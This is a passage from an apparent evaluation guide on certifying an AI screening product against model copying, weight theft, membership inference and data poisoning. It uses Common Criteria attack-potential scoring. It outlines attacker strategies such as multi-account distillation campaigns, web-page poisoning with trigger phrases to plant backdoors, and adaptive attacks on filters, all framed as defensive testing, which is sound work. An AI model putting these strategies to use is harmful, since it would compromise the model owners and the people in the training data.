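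Some measures do not suit a small model. RAND assumed that the weights fill terabytes, which makes a limit on outgoing data very effective. At one megabyte per second, stealing a terabyte takes more than 11 days, during which the theft may be noticed. If the screening model fills two gigabytes, stealing it takes 33 minutes. RAND also left out attackers who replace the weights, so the evaluator must separately try to load a doctored file. The trial thefts in SL4 are worth using at lower levels too. The company can store a worthless file of the same size under the same protection, and the laboratory can try to steal it.

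*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) later made the top level more specific. It is a preliminary draft of an overlay, which keeps the text of NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls, and adds details to it. For example, the catalogue requires two people to authorise whichever actions an organisation selects, and the draft directs organisations to emphasise operations on protected models and their keys. The draft also allows only tested and signed code to run with direct access to the weights, and requires the processors that run the model to prove their identity to each other. An evaluator can check requirements in this form one by one. But the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and is meant for companies that expect attacks by states.

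NIST is developing its own SP 800-53 overlays for AI in a project now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapted the five levels to the know-how behind AI systems. A person can pass some of that know-how to someone outside the company in a brief conversation, which no test of logins would reveal.

### Running a copying campaign

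Confirming that the query quota holds does not show that it prevents copying. For that, the evaluator has to train a copy.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims that someone copying a model may have. Accuracy means that the copy performs as well as the original in some field, which is enough for someone who wants to sell a rival product. Fidelity means that the copy gives the same answers as the original, including the same mistakes. Fidelity is more useful to someone who wants to find out privately which documents the original wrongly passes. The specimen profile tests fidelity by measuring agreement between product and copy, and a laboratory could also measure accuracy on the same documents at little extra cost.

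The profile must also state the attacker's budget, since almost any model can be copied with enough of its answers. Carlini and colleagues count an attack's tokens and queries separately. The tokens sent and received determine the bill, and the number of queries determines how long the attack takes under a rate limit. An attacker can sometimes save time by spending more. For the screening product, the budget should cover queries, accounts, time and money.

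The evaluator also needs a baseline. Many documents are easy to classify, so a substitute trained only on public documents will agree with the product fairly often without having copied anything. The table shows invented results on a test set with equal numbers of passed and held documents.

| Campaign (illustrative) | Answers obtained | Agreement with the product |
|---|---|---|
| None; substitute trained on public documents | 0 | 70% |
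| One account, up to its quota | 50,000 | 78% |
| Twenty accounts with the same payment card and similar timing | 12,000, then blocked | 73% |
| Twenty accounts with nothing obvious in common | 100,000 | 84% |

The specimen allows 80 per cent agreement after 100,000 answers, so this product fails. Its copy detector stopped one of the two campaigns that used twenty accounts, but that detection rate would tell a buyer very little. The last column is more informative, because a detector that catches the copier only after 90,000 answers has protected almost nothing. The result also depends on the laboratory's skill, since a weak substitute makes the product look safer than it is. The evaluator should therefore start from the best public language model that a real copier could afford.

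In the specimen, this test runs on a separate copy of the gateway. The copy is adequate for testing the quota but not for testing monitoring across accounts, because the laboratory's twenty accounts would be the only customers and would stand out immediately. To test the monitoring, the company should replay a month of recorded traffic from its 300 customers alongside the laboratory's queries.

The replay also measures how often the detector raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 300 customers a month, it flags three law firms or insurers for theft every month. Even if it flags none of them, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1 per cent. Replaying more months of traffic adds less evidence than it seems to, because the traffic comes from the same customers.

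### The partial extraction of 2024

Carlini and colleagues also showed that other things matter besides the number of answers. They recovered the last layer of weights from two of the smaller language models that OpenAI was selling through its interface, at a cost of under $20. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width of the layer, which cost under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

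The researchers did not obtain a working copy of any model, because the last layer is only a small part of a model. But earlier attacks that recovered weights exactly had worked only on much smaller and simpler networks. The new attack worked because the interfaces gave customers numerical details about how the model chose its words and let them influence the choice. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

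One detailed answer may therefore help an attacker as much as many simple ones. The screening company's interface currently returns a confidence score, and removing it, as the specimen requires, may do more to hinder copying than halving the quota. The laboratory can test this by running the same campaign with and without the score. If the company later adds a feature, such as highlighting the sentence that caused a "hold", the old result no longer applies.

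### What a limit per account is worth

A limit per account restricts a copier only if accounts are hard to get. Suppose the copier wants $N$ answers within a month. The quota is $q$ answers per account, opening an account costs $c$, and each answer costs $p$. The copier then pays

$$\frac{N}{q}\,c + N p$$

The table applies this to 100,000 answers at an illustrative price of 2 cents each.

| Monthly quota per account | Accounts needed | Cost if an account costs $1,000 to open | Cost if an account costs $5 to open |
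|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2 | $4,000 | $2,010 |
| 5,000 | 20 | $22,000 | $2,100 |
| 500 | 200 | $202,000 | $3,000 |

Instead of copying the model, the copier could pay clerks to label 100,000 documents at 50 cents each, for a total of $50,000. When an account costs $1,000, perhaps because the company checks that each customer is a real firm, a quota of 500 makes copying more expensive than paying the clerks. When an account costs $5, copying costs far less than $50,000 under every quota in the table. The quota is therefore about as effective as the identity check behind it, and the evaluator should test that check by applying for accounts under several names.

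The company can't give every customer a quota of 500 answers a month, because its largest customer needs 40,000. It could set a low default and raise it for customers whose business it has verified. Someone copying the model could still collect 100,000 answers in ten months through two accounts with monthly quotas of 5,000 each, so the attacker's budget must include time.

The largest copying campaigns described so far used many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of training their models on answers from its model Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

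Anthropic is the only source for these figures, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported as the company's claims. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also competes with the accused companies and used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips. The account may be true, but a laboratory could not treat it as a measured result. Anthropic also gave no false-alarm rate, and nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed.

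If the totals are roughly right, each account sent fewer than 700 queries on average, and a limit of 50,000 a month would hardly have affected an account sending that many. Usage varied widely, though. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged at least 3,400 queries each. An exchange with Claude can also contain pages of text, whereas the screening model returns one word, so someone copying the screening model would probably need far more answers to get the same amount of useful information.

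According to Anthropic, the developers bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The reseller also mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent queries in synchronised patterns, which helped link them, while Moonshot's variety of account types made coordination harder to detect. A laboratory that tested only obviously linked accounts would therefore overestimate how well the detector works. At least one test campaign should use accounts that appear unrelated and mix in ordinary queries, and the evaluator should replace blocked accounts until the budget runs out.

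The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limiting the output of systems with access to the weights. Some considered it extremely useful, and others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate customers. Either side can be right about copying through queries, depending on how much an account costs. The screening company has an advantage over a service open to the general public because it could check 300 business customers by hand.

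### Scoring an attack on privacy

In a privacy test, the laboratory plays the attacker. The detection rate is the share of training documents that the attack correctly identifies, so a high rate is bad for the company. The false-alarm rate is the share of other documents that the attack wrongly identifies as training documents.

Researchers used to score membership tests by average accuracy, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a company trained its model on letters about 100 people in a fraud investigation. An attacker has letters about 10,000 people, including those 100, and wants to identify them. An attack with a detection rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent flags 60 of the right people and 3,960 wrong ones, so the attacker learns almost nothing about anybody. Another attack, with a detection rate of only 5 per cent but a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, flags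 five of the right people and, on average, one wrong one. The second attack is the dangerous one, but its accuracy on equal numbers of training and other letters would be only 52.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the first.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found the same problem in a real attack. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, then used a simple method that labels a picture "in the training set" if the model's error on it is small. The method was right 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of pictures with the smallest errors, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it identified none of the training pictures, and it was good only at recognising pictures that had not been in the training set.

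"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting the share of training examples an attack detects at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1 per cent. It also introduces a stronger attack, LiRA, in which the attacker trains many models of the same kind, some with the document in question and some without, and checks which group the product's behaviour resembles more. This comparison corrects for documents that are easy to classify whether or not the model has seen them. At low false-alarm rates, LiRA identified ten times as many training examples as earlier attacks.

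By the rule of three, the laboratory must test about 3,000 documents from outside the training set without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent. Training the comparison models requires more resources, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the standard procedure often needs too many models to be practical.

Large models may leak less on average. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied LiRA to language models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but it scored a random training text above a random text from outside the training data less than 70 per cent of the time. Because this measure is again an average, it is more reassuring about the typical text than about the most exposed one. The screening company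 also trains its model for a narrower task on a smaller collection, so the model may behave differently.

### The most exposed documents

Even the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate can hide a serious leak if the laboratory calculates it over all documents together. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training set and nothing about anybody else. In a test on a million records, this leak raises the overall detection rate by at most one in a million, so the defence passes even though that person has no privacy.

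Their remedy is to plant records, known as canaries, that resemble the most vulnerable ones, and to measure the detection rate on those alone. For the screening company, these might be documents with unusual wording or wrong labels, because a model often has to memorise an example that fits no general pattern. Testers should also adapt the attack to the defence, because some defences only distort the numbers that ordinary membership tests use, and another attack gets around them.

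Aerni and colleagues retested five published defences in this way and found that the original evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. A laboratory that reused a vendor's evaluation could easily repeat this mistake. Attacks continue to improve. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a detection rate over 25 per cent higher than that of strong earlier methods at low false-alarm rates. A certificate should therefore name the attack used.

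The laboratory should run the test twice, once through the gateway to show what a customer could learn and once with the weights to show what a thief could learn. Removing the confidence score may improve the result at the gateway, but it does nothing once somebody has stolen the weights.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. A developer usually achieves it in training by capping the influence of each example on every adjustment of the weights and adding random noise. Let $M$ be the training program, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections that differ in one document. The program is differentially private, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models

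$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the program is almost as likely to produce a given model without the document as with it, so nobody can learn much about the document from the model. This holds for every document, including the most exposed, even if somebody steals the weights.

The parameter $\delta$ allows for rare failures and must be very small. A program that published each training document in full with a one-in-a-million chance would satisfy the definition with a $\delta$ of one in a million, but it would still publish, on average, one of the company's million documents.

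The company must also specify what its claim protects. If it protects single documents with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 and a person appears in 20 letters, the guarantee for that person is an $\varepsilon$ of 10, which gives almost no protection. A buyer who wants to protect people needs a guarantee that covers everything about each person.

NIST has pointed out that a lack of standards makes claims about differential privacy difficult to use. Its final guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), is meant to help organisations assess these claims consistently, but it isn't a certification scheme.

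### Auditing the claim

An auditor can test a claimed $\varepsilon$ with a membership test. Let $S$ contain every trained model for which the attack concludes that the document was in the training set. The probability on the left of the definition is then the detection rate, and the one on the right is the false-alarm rate:

$$\text{detection rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-alarm rate} + \delta$$

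Rearranging this gives the smallest $\varepsilon$ that is compatible with the attack's success:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\left(\frac{\text{detection rate} - \delta}{\text{false-alarm rate}}\right)$$

If the auditor confirms a detection rate of 10 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and $\delta$ is close to zero, then $\varepsilon$ is at least the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3. A vendor that claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 1 would be wrong, because an $\varepsilon$ of 1 permits a detection rate of at most 2.7 per cent. The next table gives the highest detection rate that different claims permit.

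| Claimed $\varepsilon$ | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms | At 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.03% |
| 2.3 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 8 | Almost no limit | Almost no limit | 30% |

A vendor can truthfully advertise differential privacy with an $\varepsilon$ of 8, but that guarantee does not rule out an attack that identifies almost every training document at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

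The word "confirms" matters because the auditor sees only a sample. Suppose the laboratory trains 1,000 models with a planted document and 1,000 without it, and the attack produces 100 detections and 10 false alarms. The observed rates are 10 and 1 per cent. To be cautious, the auditor should use the lower end of the confidence interval for the detection rate, as *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) does, and the upper end for the false-alarm rate. These are about 8.2 and 1.8 per cent, so the auditor can conclude only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.5, at 95 per cent confidence. To confirm a detection rate of 10 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the laboratory would need a clearer result, such as 125 detections and 3 false alarms.

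The company would take more than 160 years to carry out 2,000 monthly retrainings. A faster design is to write 2,000 unusual documents, add a random half of them to the collection and train once. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software framework for such audits, includes a method that works from many planted records, but the method assumes that the records produce independent results. If the planted documents resemble one another, the laboratory has less evidence than 2,000 independent documents would provide, as with the poisoned documents made from templates.

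The auditor must also set a threshold in advance for how confident the attack has to be before it counts a document as detected. Trying many thresholds and reporting the one that looks worst for the vendor exaggerates the leak. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that the usual confidence bound is valid if the threshold is fixed in advance, but that a threshold chosen blindly may miss much of the leak. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) uses a sensible compromise, choosing several thresholds from preliminary runs, measuring the error rates on separate runs, and dividing the permitted chance of error among the thresholds.

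An audit can disprove a vendor's claim about $\varepsilon$ but can't prove it. If the attack shows only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5, the true value could still be 8, and a better attack might reveal that. To support the claim, the evaluator has to check the vendor's calculation of $\varepsilon$ and confirm that the software caps each example's influence and adds the stated noise. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) applies this kind of auditing to differential privacy libraries, where a programming error can break the privacy guarantee in every product that uses the library, even if the underlying theorem is correct.

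A vendor without a strong guarantee may still have a good defence. Aerni and colleagues compared the five published defences with differentially private training that used very little noise. This training protected the planted records better than any of the five at similar accuracy, even though its guarantee was too weak to mean anything. A protection profile should therefore require vendors to report both the proven $\varepsilon$ and the measured leakage separately.

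## Rating how hard an attack is

Some of the laboratory's attacks, which include planting documents, training a copy of the model and running membership tests, will succeed. Under the Common Criteria, a product can still be certified after a successful attack. The evaluator estimates how much effort the attack would take a real attacker, converts this into an attack-potential score, and compares the score with the level of attacker the product is claimed to withstand.

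With a statistical defence, the evaluator must first decide what counts as a successful attack. The specimen profile allows the screening company's filter to miss one poisoned document in ten, so a single document that gets through does not violate the profile. An attack succeeds if it uses a writing style that pushes the detection rate below 90 per cent, so the evaluator rates the effort of finding and using such a style.

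### How the laboratory looks for weaknesses

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) has five levels of vulnerability analysis. At level 1, the evaluator only searches public sources for known weaknesses. At level 2, the evaluator also considers a standard list of weaknesses, without a fixed plan. At level 3, the evaluator also looks more closely at anything in the developer's documents that seemed doubtful, such as a needlessly complicated interface. At levels 4 and 5, the evaluator works through all the design evidence using a method chosen in advance.

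The standard list has five headings. The examples for the screening product are illustrative.

| Heading | Conventional example | Screening product |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | Reaching a function by a route that skips the access check | Getting documents into training without passing the filter |
| Tampering | Changing a configuration file on which the security features rely | Turning the filter down until it flags almost nothing |
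| Direct attack | Guessing a password | Trying many wordings until some get past the filter |
| Monitoring | Working out a key from how long a calculation takes | Copying the model, or running a membership test, through the gateway |
| Misuse | Following instructions that leave the product insecure | Following a manual that lets staff choose a lenient filter setting |

Monitoring includes attackers who use the product as the manual permits and learn secret information from what they observe. The method therefore already has a category for a paying customer who copies the model, although it was written with power consumption and timing in mind.

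*Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (2026), by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, describes how evaluators handle possible weaknesses. Evaluators collect them from mailing lists, forums, databases and their own earlier tests, discard those that do not apply to the product, and estimate a score for each of the rest. If the score is above the claimed level, they set the weakness aside as "residual", meaning it may remain in the certified product. They try out the others. When an attack succeeds, they recalculate its score, and if it is still within the claimed level, the developer has to deal with the weakness before the authority can issue a certificate.

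### The points

The score is the sum of the points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find, develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several separate fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted (shared under a confidentiality agreement) 3, sensitive (limited to certain teams at the developer) 7, critical (limited to a few people) 11 |
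| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary access 0, easy (under a day, fewer than ten copies of the product) 1, moderate (under a month, fewer than 100 copies) 4, difficult (a month or more, or at least 100 copies) 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The total determines which claims a successful attack defeats.

| Score | Attack potential needed | Levels of analysis at which the product fails |
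|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

A product fails if even one attack within the claimed level succeeds. The score measures only how difficult an attack is, not how much somebody wants to attack the product or, as Malacario and colleagues point out, how much damage the attack would do.

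These points come from the 2022 text. In March 2026, Common Criteria's *Publications* still listed that text as the current method and required evaluators to apply the latest errata. ISO/IEC's May 2026 edition makes the annex on vulnerability assessment normative (binding); it was informative in the 2022 text. The new edition's list of main changes does not mention new point values, but it may not include every changed figure, so an evaluator working to the 2026 edition should take the points from that edition's table.

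### Scoring the poisoning attack

Suppose an outsider wants to plant a backdoor in the screening model through public web pages. The poisoner spends three or four weeks reading about the technique and writing pages, then waits up to a month for the collector to find them and for the company to retrain. That makes two months (7 points). The poisoner is proficient (3), uses only public information (0), needs a few hours of access to the product to check the result (1), and works on an ordinary computer (0):

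$$7 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11$$

The attack needs Enhanced-Basic attack potential. If it succeeds, the product can still pass at levels 1 and 2 but fails at level 3 and above.

Now suppose the attack works only if the poisoner knows the filter's confidential settings, which only one team at the company can access. Sensitive knowledge adds 7 points, which raises the score to 18, rated Moderate. The product could then pass at level 3 as well.

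In the European Union's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, levels 1 and 2 correspond to a "substantial" certificate and levels 3 to 5 to a "high" one, according to Malacario and colleagues. An attack that scores 11 therefore rules out a "high" certificate, but one that scores 18 does not. The label can mislead buyers, because "high" at level 3 means only that the product resisted attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential.

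### How much depends on judgement

The score of 11 lies in a band only four points wide, and several of the judgements behind it are debatable. The next table shows the effect of changing one judgement at a time.

| Changed judgement | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Waiting for the retraining takes no effort, so the attack takes only a month | 8 | Basic |
| The poisoner does not need access to the product at all | 10 | Enhanced-Basic |
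| Keeping pages online for three weeks counts as access | 14 | Moderate |
| The attack needs an expert | 14 | Moderate |
| The program that generates the pages counts as specialised equipment | 15 | Moderate |
| Keeping pages online for more than a month counts as access | 20 | High |

A careful evaluator could defend any of these readings. The method counts the time needed to "sustain effort required to mount the attack", and it is unclear whether waiting counts as effort. Its definitions of access suit a smart card, which an attacker has to obtain and may destroy, but fit poorly when the attacker never touches the product and only leaves documents where the company will collect them.

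The 7 points for sensitive knowledge are also doubtful. The company earns them for keeping the settings secret, even if the filter is no better, and the poisoner may not need the settings. The method treats the factors as partly interchangeable and requires evaluators to use the lower-scoring combination. If a poisoner could find a working style by trial and error in three months, the score would be 10 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 14, so 18 would be too high. If the company had built its filter by altering a published design, the evaluator could choose any value between 0 and 3 for knowledge, and the product would fail at level 3 with 2 points but pass with 3.

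Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Malacario and colleagues describe the method as too generic, abstract and subjective. The writers of a protection profile could remove some of the uncertainty by deciding beforehand whether waiting counts as time and whether publishing a page counts as access. The laboratory should also report the points for each factor, because a rating of "Enhanced-Basic" alone does not show how close the score was to a boundary.

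### Attacks that work only some of the time

The table has no factor for the chance of success. The method's worked example converts that chance into time. Users of a terminal choose a code of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no sequences such as 7654. In the worst case the code has four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours at the terminal's limit of 60 guesses an hour.

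This attack is given a total of 1 point. But under the method's own definitions, an attack that takes more than a day requires moderate access. This one takes 42 hours, so its total would be 5. The verdict does not change, because both scores are well within Basic, but the same discrepancy in the poisoning example would move that attack up a level.

The evaluator can convert the chance of a successful poisoning in the same way. Suppose retraining tests show that a poisoner's documents plant a working backdoor only one time in five. The poisoner needs a month to prepare and then, on average, five monthly attempts, for a total of six months (17 points). This raises the score from 11 to 21, which is rated High. A defence that works only some of the time can therefore receive a much better rating by making the attacker wait for another chance.

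However, the poisoner may be able to make several attempts at once. The specimen profile allows for 1,000 poisoned documents a month, which the poisoner could divide among five trigger phrases. If each phrase still had an independent one-in-five chance, at least one would work in the first month with a probability of

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The attack would then usually take two months again, and the score would be back at 11. The laboratory can test whether 200 documents per phrase are enough.

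A query quota raises the same problem. Suppose a customer with two accounts collects 100,000 answers in three weeks and trains a substitute model in another three. With 7 points for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for access, the attack scores 14. If the company cuts the quota to 5,000 answers a month per account, collecting the same number takes ten months. The points for time rise to 19 and those for access to 10, bringing the total to 32, far beyond High. But with twenty accounts, the customer can again collect the answers in three weeks, and the score returns to 14. The points do not clearly account for the cost of opening accounts, although this cost largely determines whether the quota works.

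The company might also argue that a ten-month campaign is impossible because it replaces the model every month. Under the method, this kind of argument is valid for keys. If an attack takes two weeks and the key changes every week, the attacker has no window of opportunity. The argument is much weaker for the screening model, because successive versions give mostly the same answers and the copier can combine answers from several versions.

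### The case for a separate table

A laboratory can rate only the attacks it knows about. For conventional software, evaluators can look up known flaws in large databases. But researchers usually describe attacks on learned models in academic papers, and there are a great many such papers.

This is the main argument for ISO/IEC 25959, a planned standard on applying attack potential to deep learning (machine learning that uses many-layered networks). The proposers set it out in *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, from BSI, the British standards body. They searched Google Scholar for papers from 2022 to 2024 and counted titles containing certain phrases.

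| Phrase in the title | Papers |
|---|---|
| "Adversarial attacks" | About 2,750 |
| "Poisoning attacks" | 613 |
| "Deep learning privacy" | 568 |
| "Buffer overflow" | 57 |

A buffer overflow is a long-known software flaw in which a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold. An evaluator who spent ten minutes reading each paper in the first three rows would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. The proposers note that an evaluation at a low level is supposed to finish within a few months.

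The comparison with buffer overflows exaggerates the difference. Many of the papers will be about defences or irrelevant kinds of data, such as speech, and counting titles is a poor way to measure how many distinct attacks exist. Practitioners also report software flaws more often in databases than in papers. Malacario and colleagues estimate that the main public database published about 40,700 entries in 2024 alone. Even so, a database entry names the affected product and version, so an evaluator can discard an irrelevant one in seconds, while a paper on poisoning may apply to any model trained on similar data.

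The existing method also requires less reading at the lower levels than the proposers suggest. Under Common Criteria, evaluators at levels 1 and 2 are expected to know what appears in security bulletins and mailing lists, but they do not have to search particular conference proceedings or university theses until level 3. This saves work, but a laboratory could follow the rules at level 2 and miss most published poisoning techniques.

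The proposers want laboratories to sort papers by attack potential and set aside those whose attacks require a stronger attacker than the product is claimed to resist. For this, they want to redefine the five factors in terms researchers use: how much the attacker knows about the model, how much computing time the attack needs, how many queries it takes, and whether a person would notice the altered input. They also want guidance on matching the method's four levels to the three in EU law (basic, substantial and high).

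Their examples show how the sorting would work. For an image recogniser in a low-risk personal product, the laboratory would consider only attackers who know little about the model and do not train their own. For an automated checkout, it would concentrate on attacks that work in a real shop, such as a sticker that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one. For a self-driving car, it would assume the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the defence.

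Sorting attacks by the difficulty described in a paper can overstate how hard they are to carry out now. An attack may have taken months and a large computer to develop, but once its code is published, others may be able to use it within a day. The laboratory should rate the attack by how hard it is to carry out now, which means checking whether working code is available before setting the paper aside.

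There are precedents for a specialised table. The smart-card industry has had one for years, and ENISA lists a second version that became part of the EU scheme through an amendment in December 2025. Common Criteria's supporting documents also include one for attacks on fingerprint readers, with a document number from 2008.

The published scope of ISO/IEC 25959 covers image recognition, such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance, but allows use in other fields "where desired". The screening company could borrow the factors for queries and computing time almost unchanged, but it would have to add others, such as how many documents the poisoner must publish and for how many months. A text equivalent of an unnoticeable change might be a poisoned document that a clerk would read without suspicion.

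The standard is at an early stage. In March 2026, the *Liaison Statement* (2026) from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group in charge, described it as a working draft. The group was also starting work on ISO/IEC 26160 at the time. The group's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026) asked the editors for an updated draft by 12 June, with comments due by 31 July, and invited experts to contribute further attack scenarios.

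The editors were apparently still writing these scenarios in the autumn. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of a talk by one of the editors scheduled for 1 October, lists data poisoning among the threats and gives the talk's focus as large language models and AI agents. This goes well beyond the published scope. The abstract mentions trying out the scores on a model product only as a possible later project. For now, a laboratory would have to make its own changes to the general table and agree them with the evaluation authority.

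### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A laboratory can test a filter against every published attack of the right difficulty and still overrate it, because those attacks were not designed to defeat that particular filter. A real poisoner can study the filter first and then choose an attack.

Let $q(a)$ be the filter's detection rate against attack method $a$, and $s(a)$ the method's score. If the product claims to withstand attackers up to Enhanced-Basic, whose scores go no higher than 13, the figure that matters is the lowest detection rate such an attacker can bring about:

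$$\min_{a\,:\,s(a)\le 13} q(a)$$

A test with a fixed method $a_0$ from this range measures $q(a_0)$, which is at least the minimum and usually higher. The gap was extreme for the filter that caught nearly every trigger phrase in a footer but none in the middle of a sentence.

When researchers have attacked published defences with methods adapted to each one, they have often found much less protection than the original tests suggested. Aerni and colleagues found this with five privacy defences.

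The laboratory cannot calculate the minimum, because nobody can list every possible method. It can only search for a low value, and the certificate should state how long it searched, with what skills and with what knowledge of the filter. Withstanding a specialist for six weeks is a much harder test than withstanding 20 published attacks in an afternoon.

BSI's proposal includes knowledge of the defence in the test only in its high-risk example, where the laboratory looks for methods that can break the same or a similar defence. Many products need this at lower risk levels. If the screening company uses a published filter design, studying it adds no points for knowledge to the attack's score. An attack adapted to that filter could then score 11 or less, so laboratories should test even fairly modest claims with adaptive attacks.

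Adaptive testing also makes scoring harder. The evaluator may need only a week to find a style that gets past the filter, because the company has handed over the filter's design. An outsider would have to obtain the design or spend longer on trial and error. The evaluator therefore has to estimate an outsider's effort for each route and use the lower score.

### Attackers with AI assistance

A score reflects attackers' abilities at the time of the evaluation. If AI systems make attackers faster or more skilled, the same attack may later deserve a lower score, even though the product hasn't changed. ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a panel description for the 2026 conference, lists the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is reshaping, but gives no figures.

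The point table shows how large the effect could be if an assistant let a layman do what used to require a proficient person and, in some cases, also cut the time from two months to one.

| Poisoning attack | Score at certification | Layman with an assistant | Layman with an assistant, in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| With public knowledge | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) | 8 (Basic) | 5 (Basic) |
| With sensitive knowledge | 18 (Moderate) | 15 (Moderate) | 12 (Enhanced-Basic) |

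A product certified at level 2 could have passed with the attack in the top row as an acceptable residual weakness, but it would fail if the same attack scored 8. A product certified at level 3 would still pass if the score in the bottom row fell by 3 points, but not if it fell by 6.

Common Criteria similarly notes that people need little expertise to use an attack tool once it is freely distributed on the internet. An assistant that anyone can use would presumably count as standard equipment, which adds no points. If only a few organisations had access to it, it would count as specialised or bespoke. A layman using it would then score 3 points less for expertise but at least 4 more for equipment, so the evaluator would use the original, lower score. By this reasoning, an assistant lowers the rating only once it becomes widely available.

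An assistant would not lower every factor. It can help the poisoner write pages faster, but the collector still runs once a month. In the original example, if preparation shrank from four weeks to one, the attack would take about five weeks and still earn 7 points. Secret settings also remain secret unless the assistant helps the attacker infer them. Scores that depend mainly on expertise are therefore likely to go out of date sooner than those that depend on waiting or on tightly controlled access.

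Laboratories will have assistants too, and could use them to sort thousands of papers or to write poisoned documents in styles no evaluator would have thought of. The conference panel's description mentions two risks, unreliable analysis and evaluators losing their skills. But an evaluator who uses the same public tools as an attacker will at least produce a score that is realistic on the day of the test.

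The profile's writers could also require a margin. For a claim of resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers, they could treat any successful attack that scores below 20 as a failure, instead of any below 14. The attack with sensitive knowledge, which scores 18, would then be a reason to improve the filter before certification. A margin would make certificates harder to get, and its size would be a guess about future tools.

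Without a margin, somebody has to notice that the score has fallen. Under the EU scheme, as Malacario and colleagues describe it, the certificate holder reassesses the product when a vulnerability that may affect it becomes known. They propose to speed this up by deriving attack potential from the severity scores in the public database. That could work well for a flaw in the gateway's software, but a poisoning technique from a paper will often have no database entry, and nobody has a reason to publish one when an old technique merely becomes easier.

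## Reaching a verdict and keeping the certificate valid

A laboratory has to reach a verdict before anyone can notice that a score has fallen. Testing the screening company's product requires much more access than a customer account provides, and the table shows what each level of access allows.

| Access | Tests it allows | What the laboratory still can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Quotas, copying, and membership tests through the gateway | Poisoning, and what a thief could learn from the weights |
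| Account and weights | Also scans for backdoors and privacy tests on the weights | The filter's detection rate |
| Account, weights, training data and training program | Also planted documents, repeated training and checks of provenance | How the publisher made the downloaded language model |

The laboratory also needs records of past training runs. If the company trained ten models in one month and released the one that scored best on a known test, that score is partly luck, and the laboratory could find this out only from the records.

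### Secrecy and embedded evaluators

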